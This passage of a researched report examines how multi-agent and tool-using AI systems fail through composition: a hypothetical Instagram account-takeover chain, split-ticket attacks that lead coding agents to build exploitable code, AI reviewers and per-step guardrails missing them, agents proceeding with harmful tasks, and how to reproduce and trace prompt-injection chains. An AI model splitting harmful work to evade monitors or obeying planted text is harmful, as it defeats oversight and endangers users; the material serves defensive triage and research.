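In *Imagining the Instagram Recovery Exploit as a Multi-Agent Composition Issue*, joe-b-security works out how the same takeover could happen in a system of several agents that each do their own job correctly. This is a reconstruction by someone who had no view of Meta's system and wrote before Meta's letter. Meta has not described its tool as a group of agents. In the imagined design, each part knows something relevant and relies on another part for the rest:

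| Part | What it knows | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line support agent | The person asking for the reset supplied the new address | It leaves the address for later steps to check |
| Risk check agent | The session comes from the expected region | It assumes another agent has already checked the address |
| Recovery agent | The reset gives full control to whoever holds the new address | It assumes the address was checked before the task arrived |
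| Account service | The address on file is different | No agent asks it to compare the two addresses |

Anyone who saw the whole table would refuse the request. No agent sees all of these facts, because the handoffs pass on conclusions without the evidence. The front-line agent tells the recovery agent to recover an account and send the code to a given contact address. It leaves out the conversation, which would show that the address came from the person asking for the reset. The risk check agent examines only the session and reports that the risk is acceptable, but the recovery agent treats this as approval of the whole request, including the new address.

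The task also broadens, from helping a genuine owner who is locked out to resetting the account for whoever holds the listed contact by the time it reaches the recovery agent.

joe-b-security acknowledges that one agent with the same tools could make the same mistake, but thinks that dividing the work makes the mistake easier to make and harder to notice. That is plausible, though the reconstruction doesn't test it. The real case suggests that evidence can get lost without several agents, since Meta places the failed comparison in a separate code path. A web form can lose track of who supplied an address just as easily.

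Forwarding the whole conversation to the recovery agent would restore the evidence, but it would also show the attacker's text to an agent that can reset passwords. An attacker can steer an agent's reasoning through the text it reads, so joe-b-security wants ordinary code to compare the addresses before any reset. The host can still log the full conversation for investigators without showing it to the recovery agent.

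### What a triager needs to recover

A triager needs a record of who supplied each value in the harmful action, when they supplied it, and what it replaced. In the Instagram case, that record would show that the requester had supplied the address during the same conversation and that the account previously had a different one. In the supplier example, it would identify the brochure as the source. Microsoft recommends that hosts track the origin of text in the context. The same record should also link each memory note to the session and content that produced it, and each summary to the text it replaced.

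The triager also needs to know what permissions were in force when the action ran, because the settings may have changed since. That includes whose token the host used, whether it should still have been valid, which approvals the user had switched off, and what authority came with any delegated task. For Instagram, it also includes whether two-factor authentication was on, since that largely determined whether a password reset led to a takeover.

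Finally, the triager needs the full text of each handoff as the receiving component got it. An agent's later summary of its own run is a poor substitute because it may omit the detail that mattered. Microsoft identifies a similar weakness in approval prompts, where an agent's description can disguise what the agent is about to do, and recommends building the prompts from the actual tool calls.

Outside researchers rarely have these records. Someone who tested the Instagram flaw on two of their own accounts would have the chat and the email, while Meta would have the internal requests and the account's history. The researcher can help the vendor find its records before it deletes them by reporting the exact times, the accounts involved and the entire conversation. If the host, the tools and the memory belong to different companies, the triager may have to ask each company for its records.

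## What reviewers and filters miss when they see one step at a time

Even with complete records, a triager still has to notice that the steps are harmful in combination. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most automated guardrails in production judge each tool call separately. Researchers have begun to measure what such checks miss, and one of the most detailed experiments uses ordinary programming work.

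### Three harmless tickets

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether coding agents would build a security flaw if an attacker divided it among routine work tickets. The attacker is someone who can write tickets, such as a malicious insider, and the agent never receives a request that looks harmful.

In the main example, the first ticket adds a free-form metadata field to the user records of a web application. The second adds an endpoint (an address that accepts requests) that lets users update the field. The updates are lost on saving, so the third ticket fixes that with a one-line change from the database library's manual. Each ticket is reasonable and the bug fix is correct, but together they let any signed-in user add whatever fields they like to their own record.

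In this example, the injected fields go into the metadata and don't change the user's actual role, so they give nobody extra powers until some other code trusts the metadata. Steinberg and Gal count this type of chain as exploited once the injected fields persist.

The benchmark has 199 chains of three tickets, covering ten web applications, 31 types of weakness and five programming languages. Each chain comes with a script that attacks the running application and reports whether the attack worked. Steinberg and Gal kept a chain only if the attack failed after each of the first two tickets but succeeded after the third. Anyone who approved the first two tickets would therefore have been right about the code at that point. The researchers kept about half of roughly 400 candidates. They also repeated 100 successful attacks by hand, and all were real.

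Nine agents from six companies implemented the tickets. Each ticket got a fresh session, so the agent had the code from earlier tickets but no memory of writing it. The finished code was exploitable in 53.3% of ticket chains for Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest rate, and 85.9% for GPT 5.3, the highest. The agents refused only twice across all these runs. The models tested are now well behind the best available.

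Four of the agents also received direct requests that each described a whole change in one prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced exploitable code, while Opus 4.6 produced it 1.9% of the time, GPT 5.4 9.3% and GPT 5.3 20.4%. The Claude models mostly refused, and the GPT models mostly wrote a safer version.

That is a large difference, but the comparison is not clean. Steinberg and Gal present the direct test as covering the same chains, yet 1.9%, 9.3% and 20.4% cannot be shares of 199. They match 1, 5 and 11 out of 54, so the direct test probably covered a subset. The wording of the prompts may also have mattered. The direct prompts supposedly described a feature without asking for a vulnerability, but one of Claude's refusals reads, "The request explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability". If some prompts named the flaw, part of the difference comes from naming it rather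 than from splitting up the work.

Steinberg and Gal also ran all three tickets in one session, so that the agent remembered the earlier ones. The exploit rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT 5.3, 15.4 for Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT 5.4, and barely changed for the Gemini and Kimi models. They write that memory closes about half the gap between split tickets and direct requests. By their figures, it closes between 4% and 35% of the gap for the GPT, Sonnet and Opus models, so forgetting explains even less of the gap than they suggest.

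### What the code reviewers caught

Ten AI reviewer configurations then judged the code. Each received the combined change from all three tickets, so the experiment measures what reviewers miss when they can see the whole sequence. Reviewers would presumably do worse if they saw one ticket at a time, but Steinberg and Gal did not test this.

When told to act as a senior engineer doing a normal review, the reviewer models approved 24.8% of the exploitable changes on average. Gemini 3 Flash approved the fewest (9.5%), and a version of Grok 4.20 approved the most (38.2%). The average fell to 16.4% when the models were also given the rest of the application's code.

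Five reviewers also worked under different instructions, which told them to think like an attacker and try to write a working exploit. These are the shares of exploitable changes that each one approved:

| Reviewer | Combined change, normal review | Whole codebase, normal review | Combined change, told to attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
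| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

For four of the five models, the new instructions helped more than the extra code did, and the extra code made Gemma worse. Seeing too little code is therefore only part of the problem. A reviewer can have all the evidence and still approve the change because nobody asked it to look for an attack.

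Some of these gains may come from reviewers rejecting more changes overall. Steinberg and Gal checked this only for Gemma, which under the attacker instructions rejected 28 of 608 real changes maintainers had merged (4.6%), and 12% in one project. They also acknowledge that they curated the chains against reviewers with the normal instructions, so the 24.8% may overstate how often such reviewers miss flaws of this kind. An attacker who knew about the attacker instructions could also write tickets to get around them.

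The benchmark also lacks a comparison with ordinary flaws, which AI reviewers often miss too. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that Copilot often failed to detect basic problems such as SQL injection, where a user's input becomes part of a database command. Without testing single-change flaws of similar difficulty in the same applications, we can't tell how much of the 24.8% is due to composition.

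### Judging a whole plan before it runs

A check can also happen before any agent has acted. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, for a 2026 AAAI symposium) studies orchestrators, models that split a request into subtasks and assign them to other agents. In one scenario, an employee asks for customer account data to be synchronised with a cloud reporting service so that board members can view it on their personal devices. The orchestrator plans three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with automatic updates. Company policy requires a data protection agreement before such data goes to an outside service, and none is in place.

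The researchers used two methods together to catch this after planning but before the first action. The first is a simple form of taint tracking, in which four fixed rules check the plan for signs of data going outside the company, retrieval of more data than the task needs, changes deployed without approval, and personal details that could identify someone when combined. A rule can connect two subtasks, such as a bulk retrieval in the first and an external destination in the third.

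The second method, the Compositional Intent Verifier, is a language model that reads all the subtasks together and labels the plan "unsafe", "safe" or "uncertain", with a probability. To label a plan "unsafe", it must cite the policy clause that the plan breaks. Ahad and colleagues propose automatically rejecting plans when the probability is above 0.85 and sending borderline cases to a person.

The researchers tested 14 requests from finance, information security and human resources. A language model wrote the requests so that the researchers' knowledge of the filters wouldn't influence the phrasing. By their count, 10 of the 14 (71%) led to plans that broke policy even though every subtask passed six families of classifiers. They report that the two methods together caught all ten with no false alarms, and conclude that checking the plan before dispatch is "both necessary and sufficient".

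### What 14 scenarios can support

The claim about six classifiers is too strong. Only two could block a subtask, and those two flagged none of the 42. Another, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42, but it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones. PromptGuard examined whole plans instead of subtasks and flagged every harmless plan. The classifiers are general filters for things like toxic language and prompt injection, so they unsurprisingly don't enforce a company's rules on data agreements.

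A better judge could find problems in single steps. When a language model scored each subtask alone against the policy, 12 of the 14 scenarios had at least one subtask that scored at least 4 out of 5, the threshold for a violation in a whole plan. In a separate analysis, a judge identified a violation within a single step in all 14. Ahad and colleagues accept that the violations can be seen in single steps, and place the gap between "surface-form detection and semantic reasoning". This undercuts "necessary", at least for these scenarios. But the judge was not a reliable filter, because it also gave high scores to 5 of 14 requests rewritten to comply with policy.

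"Sufficient" is a worse problem because a request counted as a confirmed attack only if the verifier rated its plan unsafe, so the verifier was certain to detect every confirmed attack. It rated the other four plans "uncertain", although the policy judge had scored all four as violations and the taint rules had fired on three. If those four plans did break policy, the verifier missed 4 of 14. Of the ten it rated unsafe, only four had a probability above 0.85, so the proposed system would have blocked those four by itself and left six for a person to decide.

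The zero false-positive rate comes from eight harmless plans, because two of the ten requests the researchers prepared produced no plan. A verifier that wrongly rejected 31% of harmless plans would still make no errors on eight of them about one time in twenty. The tested verifier also accepted the five compliant rewrites that the policy judge had misjudged, which is mildly encouraging, but a company that runs thousands of plans a day would need far more evidence.

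The study used simulated agents, so no data was actually sent. It suggests only that general-purpose filters can approve every part of a plan that breaks a specific policy, and that a model given the policy and the whole plan can sometimes explain how the plan breaks it. A host could also stop the data later, when an agent tries to publish it, which is another reason to doubt that the check has to happen before dispatch.

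### From tickets to running agents

Code is a convenient stand-in for a chain of agent actions because the finished change sits in one place and a script can attack it repeatedly. A running agent is harder to test because it depends on stored state, and some of its actions may be impossible to undo by the time anyone reviews them. The attacker in MOSAIC-Bench also has more control, writing the agent's instructions, while the attacker behind the web-page leak controlled only a page the agent read. The exploit rates therefore don't carry over to running agents, but other researchers have looked for the same pattern there.

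*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares seeing one step with seeing all of them, which MOSAIC-Bench does not do. Its 600 tasks involve everyday accidents, not attacks. In one, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A matching harmless version changes only the tub's temperature. A model could usually tell the two versions apart when it saw all the pages, but not when it saw only one.

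Recognising the harm did not reliably stop the agents. General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi went ahead with 17.5% to 91.6% of the harmful tasks, depending on the model and its settings, although they had almost always opened the decisive page. Zhou and colleagues showed some of the same models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks, including most of those they had gone ahead with. A separate reviewer with one question may therefore do better than an agent that is also trying to finish a task. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but they completed only 24% to 84% of the harmless versions.

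In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 80 research-agent runs in which a monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. A checker that read each proposed call together with the earlier ones caught 63 of these runs. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. The researchers suspect that data leaks follow different patterns from the chemical and biological sequences the checker was designed for. This weakness matters for security teams, who would mostly use the checker to catch data leaks.

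Persistent attackers can also get past a check on the full history. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) instructed a GPT-4.1 agent to weigh harms and benefits across the entire conversation before each tool call. This cut the attacks' success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt the rate was back up to 86.7%. These attackers knew a lot about the agent's environment. In a smaller test on real MCP tools, attackers who had to discover the environment themselves succeeded 35.5% of the time against an undefended agent.

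More text does not guarantee better detection. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a Claude model the complete log of many sessions. Its detection rate fell by about half when the attacks were visible only across sessions, even though the log fitted easily in its context. The rate fell less for a reader that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments. The test had two sets of 54 scenarios and used one family of models, and Azarafrooz works for a security startup, so independent replication would be useful.

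Skills are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install in an agent, and the evidence that combining them causes harm is mixed. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), skills posed almost no risk of harmful data flows when tested alone, but attacks succeeded more than 33% of the time when the skills were combined. In tests for *CompoSkill* (2026), at least half of the combined risk remained after three widely used scanners, which inspect one skill at a time, had removed every skill they flagged. In a control experiment in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), however, the model attempted the harmful action most often, in 17 of 18 runs, when it had no skills installed. Combining skills can make a harmful action possible, but in this experiment whether the model attempted it depended on the model's own tendencies.

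Composition is only one source of missed attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that inspects each tool call before it runs, and its error analysis attributes 17.5% of the guard's misses to risks that spread over several steps. Other common causes were failing to spot malicious intent and misunderstanding what a tool does. These shares depend on the mix of test cases, but a team that fixed only its handling of multi-step risks would probably still miss many attacks. Stricter checks would also flag more legitimate work, since 43.6% of the guard's false alarms were legitimate uses of sensitive tools.

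### Human reviewers

There is little direct evidence about human reviewers. Steinberg and Gal asked five outside reviewers with coding experience to read the tickets from the 21 chains that had best evaded the AI reviewers. In at least 80% of their judgments, they saw nothing suspicious. They did not see the code, so this shows that the tickets were plausible but not that an engineer would have approved the code.

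Zhou and colleagues came closer to a real test with two human annotators. When the annotators saw one page at a time, they flagged 2 of 144 pages from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless ones, so they could not distinguish them. When asked about entire tasks, they would have refused every harmful one and completed 71 of 72 harmless ones. People can combine the facts when a task is short and somebody has laid it out for them.

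In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people supervising a programming agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed those defects.

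Asking people to approve every action doesn't solve this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative.

Security triagers have an advantage over most of these participants because a good report identifies the harm and lists the steps, much as the attacker instructions focused the AI code reviewers. They lose some of that advantage if the vendor splits the report by component and sends each part to a different team. No study described here tested triagers. A fair experiment would give some triagers whole chains and others the same chains split by component, mix in single-component flaws and harmless sequences, and compare misses and false alarms.

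## Reproducing a failure that does not happen every time

A triager who has the whole chain in writing still has to reproduce the failure. The invoice bug appeared on every attempt, so one failed attempt to reproduce it would have been good evidence against the report. With an agent, one failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the model may have chosen a different tool that time or the vendor may have changed something since the researcher's test.

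### What has to match

A researcher outside the company controls few of the conditions that decide whether a chain recurs:

| Condition | How a difference can break the chain | What an outside reporter can see or freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer version ignores the planted text | Can usually see a product name, but cannot keep an old version running |
| System prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model) | New wording tells the model to ask first | Usually neither |
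| Tool set | A tool's description changes and the model picks another tool | Can list the tools, but cannot freeze those that other companies run |
| Permissions | The host asks for consent where it did not before | Can restore personal settings, but not an administrator's policy |
| Memory | The test account lacks the note that started the chain | Can often read saved notes, but not which ones the host loaded |
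| Third-party content | The page has changed or disappeared | Can freeze a page on their own server, but not anybody else's |
| Sampling (the model's random choice among likely next words) | The model stops early or words a tool call differently | Usually neither |

A vendor with good records can restore most of these conditions, but not the model's sampling. Developers can set a model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word every time. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models still vary, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the provider processes together. Some current models do not accept a temperature setting at all. Shah observed that a local model handling one request at a time repeated its output exactly when given a fixed seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. *Replayable Financial Agents*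 (2026), however, treats a seed as useful information but not a guarantee, even on a local machine.

The position of the planted text matters too. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks on a small older model succeeded 60% of the time when the text arrived in the first of five turns, and never when it arrived in the fifth. The experiment had only 20 scenarios, but it distinguishes an agent that reads the text and ignores it from one that finishes before reaching it. A triager who sees no leak should check which of these happened, because an attempt in which the agent never read the text is not evidence that the model resists the attack.

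### How reliable steps make an unreliable chain

Let pᵢ be the probability that step i succeeds, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The steps may influence one another, because each pᵢ already takes the earlier steps into account.

If a failure depends on a chain of four independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 41% of the time. That is below the 50% reproduction rate that OpenAI requires for third-party prompt injection. To reach 50%, each step would have to succeed 84% of the time in a four-step chain and 93% of the time in a ten-step chain. Longer chains are therefore less likely to meet a fixed threshold, even when every step is dependable.

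Each try of the four-step chain has about a 59% chance of showing nothing, so a triager who tries it three times will see nothing about 21% of the time (0.59³). Six tries would reduce that to 4%. Even ten failed attempts to reproduce a chain rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, because a chain that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

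Small tests are also unreliable for deciding whether a chain meets the threshold. OpenAI's announcement gives the rate but not the number of attempts. If a programme requires five successes in ten attempts, a chain with a true rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 17% of the time. Requiring fifty successes in a hundred would reduce the 40% chain's chance of passing to about 3%.

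Selective reporting makes this worse. A researcher who runs three batches of ten on the 40% chain and submits only the best one will have a passing batch about 75% of the time. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* proposes that reports of flaws found by AI state how many runs and retries they took. Those counts would expose selective reporting if the researcher gave them honestly.

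### A threshold or a count of attacks

The main reason to require a minimum success rate is that triage time is scarce. The Eclipse Foundation points out that a polished AI-written report can leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. A minimum rate keeps triagers from chasing something that happened only once.

Low success rates also make a fix slow to check. If a chain succeeds 8% of the time, an engineer needs 36 clean runs before the chance of getting that result with an ineffective fix drops below 5%. At five minutes a run, that takes three hours, several times what Elastic's engineers spend on a typical report.

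An attacker, however, can keep trying. If each try has an 8% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. The attacker can also target many people at once. If 1,000 people's agents read a malicious page and the average success rate is 8%, the expected number of victims is 80. This expected number is correct even if the tries are not independent, as long as the 8% average is accurate for real users.

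Anthropic has tested its browser agent against an attacker that gets 100 attempts per environment and adapts its methods. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how attack success grows over repeated attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gives a single score.

The 98% figure is too high when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 16% of the time against half the targets and never against the other half. The average is still 8%, but 50 attempts succeed against only about half the targets. Differences like this may explain the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts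 was 57.1%.

The success rate of a first attempt can be a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed after many attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests on 1,024 browser tasks, with up to 64 attempts on each. Against GPT-5.5, the original planted text worked on 0.49% of tasks. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, 64 attempts at that rate would succeed on about 27% of tasks, but an attacker who learned from failures and revised the text succeeded on 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the original text worked on 2.05% of tasks. The same calculation gives 73%, but the attacker succeeded on only 31%.

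An attempt to reproduce the failure can also change the system under test and affect later attempts. An agent's memory may contain a note from an earlier attempt, or the vendor may block an account after several suspicious attempts.

Published attack rates are a poor substitute for repeating the reported chain. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, but contestants were trying many different attacks. The rates also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that success after 15 attempts in one general test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that none of 129 browser scenarios worked against Opus 5. An accurate report may therefore fail to reproduce months later because the model has improved.

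*The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, distinguishes between counting an attack as successful if at least one attempt works and counting it only if every attempt works. A chain with a 90% success rate has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row. A programme has to state which count it uses. The 50% rule is a sensible condition for paying a researcher, but as a test of whether users are in danger, it will miss chains that an attacker can easily repeat.

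Security teams already accept some flaws that appear only occasionally. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux kernel crash that occurred only when two operations overlapped within a very short interval. The crash report included no reliable way to reproduce it. An AI agent worked out the cause and, after many failures, wrote a proof of concept within several hours. The flaw received a CVE and a $10,000 bounty, and the fix was one line. An explanation of the cause can make an unreliable demonstration credible, and teams should accept such evidence for failures in a chain of agents, tools and services too.

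### When the proof of concept runs but proves little

A demonstration that works every time can still mislead. In the same paper, Bajaj and colleagues had agents look for flaws in about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept that they had run against local copies they set up themselves.

A second group of agents then narrowed the list to flaws that a remote attacker could control, about half of the total. The researchers checked those by hand and still found many false positives, but they give no count, so the error rate is unknown. Some of the reports the agents removed may also have been real flaws outside the chosen scope.

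Some flaws were exploitable only in the test set-up. In one working proof of concept, triggering an automated workflow exposed cloud credentials, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's GitHub credentials could trigger it.

Other reports were wrong about who should have access. A third-party application had permission to reach two users' accounts. The agent inferred that one user could now read the other's data, but the business allowed both users to see the same data. This mistake is a particular risk with composition failures, because the researcher has to show that the sequence broke a rule, and that rule may exist only in the customer's business practice.

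Bajaj and colleagues suggest using test environments that mirror production. For some flaws, they patched the suspect code and reran the proof-of-concept attack. If the attack still works after the patch, the researcher has probably blamed the wrong code.

### Recording a run and replaying it

"Replay" can mean two things. In a stored replay, the program reuses the model's recorded answers, so an engineer can examine the same decisions repeatedly. In a live rerun, the model generates new answers and may act differently, so engineers can estimate a success rate by running it many times. *PACE* (2026) distinguishes the two and labels live reruns non-deterministic replications. *NovaFabric* (2026) treats a rerun a month later as a new experiment because hosted models change over time.

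A replay has no stored result to return if the agent makes a call that was not recorded, such as opening a different file. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls, and resetting the simulated environment between attempts if tools can change it.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) measures how often recorded failures can be reproduced. Liu and Lu took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and reran the recorded code without calling a model. Under the documented settings, 42 runs produced the same printed output, database changes and test result as before. Also resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised that number to 68.

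Of the 20 runs that used several apps, none repeated under the documented settings, but 18 did after the reset. The result under the documented settings is discouraging for anyone trying to rebuild a chain, although all 20 runs also logged in repeatedly, which may be the real cause. Most mismatches were harmless. In 24 of the 25 runs where the printed expiry details of a login token differed, the database changes and test result still matched. In four other runs, the database contents differed even though the printed output and test result were the same.

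In one case Liu and Lu tested, two rebuilt versions of a run passed every check, but the first had issued 20 different login tokens and the second had issued the same token repeatedly. They then logged out of the current session in both. In the first version, an older token still worked and could change a playlist. In the second, the older token was identical to the current one, so logging out cancelled it and the service refused the request. A triager investigating whether a credential outlives its session could reach opposite conclusions depending on which version they used.

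Replay can also test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. An engineer can then replay some recorded steps and run others live with new code. For example, if a refund was too large, the replay supplies the model's original request and runs the repaired refund tool on it.

On six small incidents, these tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code every time. A comparison method that took every step from the recording could not tell the two versions apart because it never ran the repaired tool. Chawla and Koul used simulated models and three-step incidents, so their results do not show how well the method handles a long run with a live model. A recording also covers only one input. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the 192 small changes the researchers made to the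 repaired tools.

### Finding the decisive step

A recording shows the triager every step but not which one caused the harm. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer message with planted instructions, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The refund call does the damage, but the agent made the decision in an earlier step.

Most measurements come from Who&When, a collection of failed runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). For each run, experts marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. In the first tests, each of three prompting methods led a model to the correct step in fewer than 9% of the longer logs.

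Accuracy has risen since then but remains modest. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how errors spread from one step to later ones, then ask a model whether correcting each suspected step would have made the run succeed. They found the exact step in 50% of machine-generated logs and 33% of the longer handmade ones, compared with 19% and 4% for random guessing.

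Newer models perform about as well with a plain request. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 along with Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. These models named the exact step in 43% to 52% of logs averaging nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of logs averaging 29. They named the responsible agent more often, in 57% to 82% of logs. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a test set of only 28, which would mean the best and worst models differed by four logs.

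A prediction that is slightly off may still help a triager, but predictions on long logs can be far off. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small open-weight model, many predictions for the handmade logs were off by more than 30 steps.

These logs record agents that got ordinary tasks wrong, and the benchmark assumes that one step was the decisive mistake. That assumption fits composition failures badly, because every step may be permitted and the harm may require two of them together. Shah's method can divide responsibility among steps. It reruns the agent many times, keeping some of the original actions fixed and letting the agent choose the others again, then measures how much each fixed action raises the chance of harm, averaged over different combinations. In an artificial example where harm required two particular steps, the method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45,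 and a third step about zero. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known answers. It requires many reruns and safe substitutes for tools with real effects.

For prompt injection, *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a narrower question. Starting from a suspicious tool call, the system uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect each call to the information that prompted it, marks calls that do not fit the user's request, and traces them back to outside content. In 94% of attacks, it identified the log entry where the planted text came in. In a comparison on 100 attacks, seven other methods identified it 40% to 76% of the time.

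Knowing the entry point can reveal damage that isn't visible in the last step. In one example, an investigator notices only that the agent cleared its working memory. By tracing backwards, the investigator finds that the agent had earlier registered an attacker's access key, which can now be revoked.

The 94% figure comes from successful attacks in which a suspicious call had already been identified. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers replaced the connections drawn from the agent's reasoning with the order of the calls. Vendors that do not keep reasoning records are therefore likely to get worse results. The method also would not explain the salary email, because no outsider had planted any text.

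### What to send with a chain

The evidence package below is for the web-page leak, and its figures are invented. It is based partly on the Eclipse Foundation's list and on *PACE*, which records exact software revisions, a fingerprint of the policy settings and a separate code for technical failures.

| Item | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|
| Broken rule | The user asked for a summary, but text on the page caused a private file to leave the machine |
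| Set-up | Host and server versions, displayed model name, connected tools, consent settings and the time of every run |
| Unknowns | System prompt, sampling settings and exact model version |
| Difference from normal use | The researcher connected the file-conversion server by hand, and default installations do not include it |
| Content | A private copy of the page as the agent received it |
| Starting state | New account, empty memory and a dummy file, all reset before each run |
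| Recordings | Every message, tool call and result from one successful run and one failed run |
| Attempts | 20 runs: the agent read the page in 20, opened the file in 12 and sent it out in 9 |
| Technical failures | Two further runs stopped with a network error before the agent read the page |
| Comparison | 20 runs with the planted text removed: the agent never opened the file |

The comparison runs matter because an agent might open the file for some other reason. The success rates for the three steps are 100%, 60% and 75%, which multiply to 45% for the whole chain. The package has only 20 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the chain meets a 50% threshold.

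Knowing how often the chain succeeds helps the vendor interpret its own results. If the vendor's engineers try the chain ten times and it never works, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A chain that works 45% of the time would fail ten times in a row in only about one in 400 such tests. Even at a 23% success rate, this would happen only about 7% of the time. Before closing the report, the engineers should compare their set-up with the researcher's, starting with the system prompt and the model version, which the researcher could not see.

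## Turning a suspected failure into a formal model and a replayed test

Rerunning a chain shows how often it works in one set-up, but not whether the fault lies in that set-up or in the rules that all such systems follow. A fault in the rules can come back with the next model or server. Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread to look for such faults. It turns the published specifications of agent protocols into a formal model, automatically searches that model for forbidden outcomes, and then tries to repeat what it finds on real software.

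### From a specification to a searchable model

First, someone manually collects a protocol's specification, data formats, developer documentation and official code, and ranks the specification above the code and the code above examples. If the ranking cannot settle a disagreement between sources, they record it as an ambiguity.

A partly automated step then extracts the clauses that affect behaviour or security and records whom each one binds and how strongly. Specifications use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for an option. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), for example, servers must sanitise tool outputs, while clients should log tool usage. AgentThread discards any clause whose text it cannot find in the source document, which guards against clauses a language model made up. MCP yielded 37 clauses.

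AgentThread builds two kinds of records from these. Transitions describe what each participant can do, under what conditions, and what changes as a result. Properties describe what should always be true. A compiler translates both into TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can check them.

A TLA+ model has a starting state, a list of allowed steps and one or more invariants, which are rules that must hold in every state the system can reach. The model checker, a program called TLC, applies every allowed step to the starting state, then to each resulting state, and so on. If it reaches a state that breaks an invariant, it stops and prints the shortest sequence of steps that leads there. A model checker covers every sequence up to a set size, whereas testing samples only a few.

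One of AgentThread's findings about MCP is small enough to follow in full. A session can be absent, open or closed, and its credential can be absent, active or revoked. Opening a session issues a credential, and closing it ends the session. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, a forerunner of AgentThread, write the invariant for each session s as

session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"

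In TLC's counterexample, a session opens and then closes, but its credential stays active. These two steps break the rule without an attacker. Anyone who had copied the credential could keep using it. The MCP specification recommended limits on how long tokens last but did not require servers to revoke them when a session closed.

This result is already out of date because Model Context Protocol removed sessions in July 2026, leaving no session to close. A server that needs to keep data between calls now issues a handle, such as an identifier for a shopping basket. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns that handles outlive any single connection and advises servers to check the caller's authorisation on every call. A forgotten handle could therefore cause much the same problem as a forgotten credential, but an engineer would have to write a new invariant and run the search again to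 check this.

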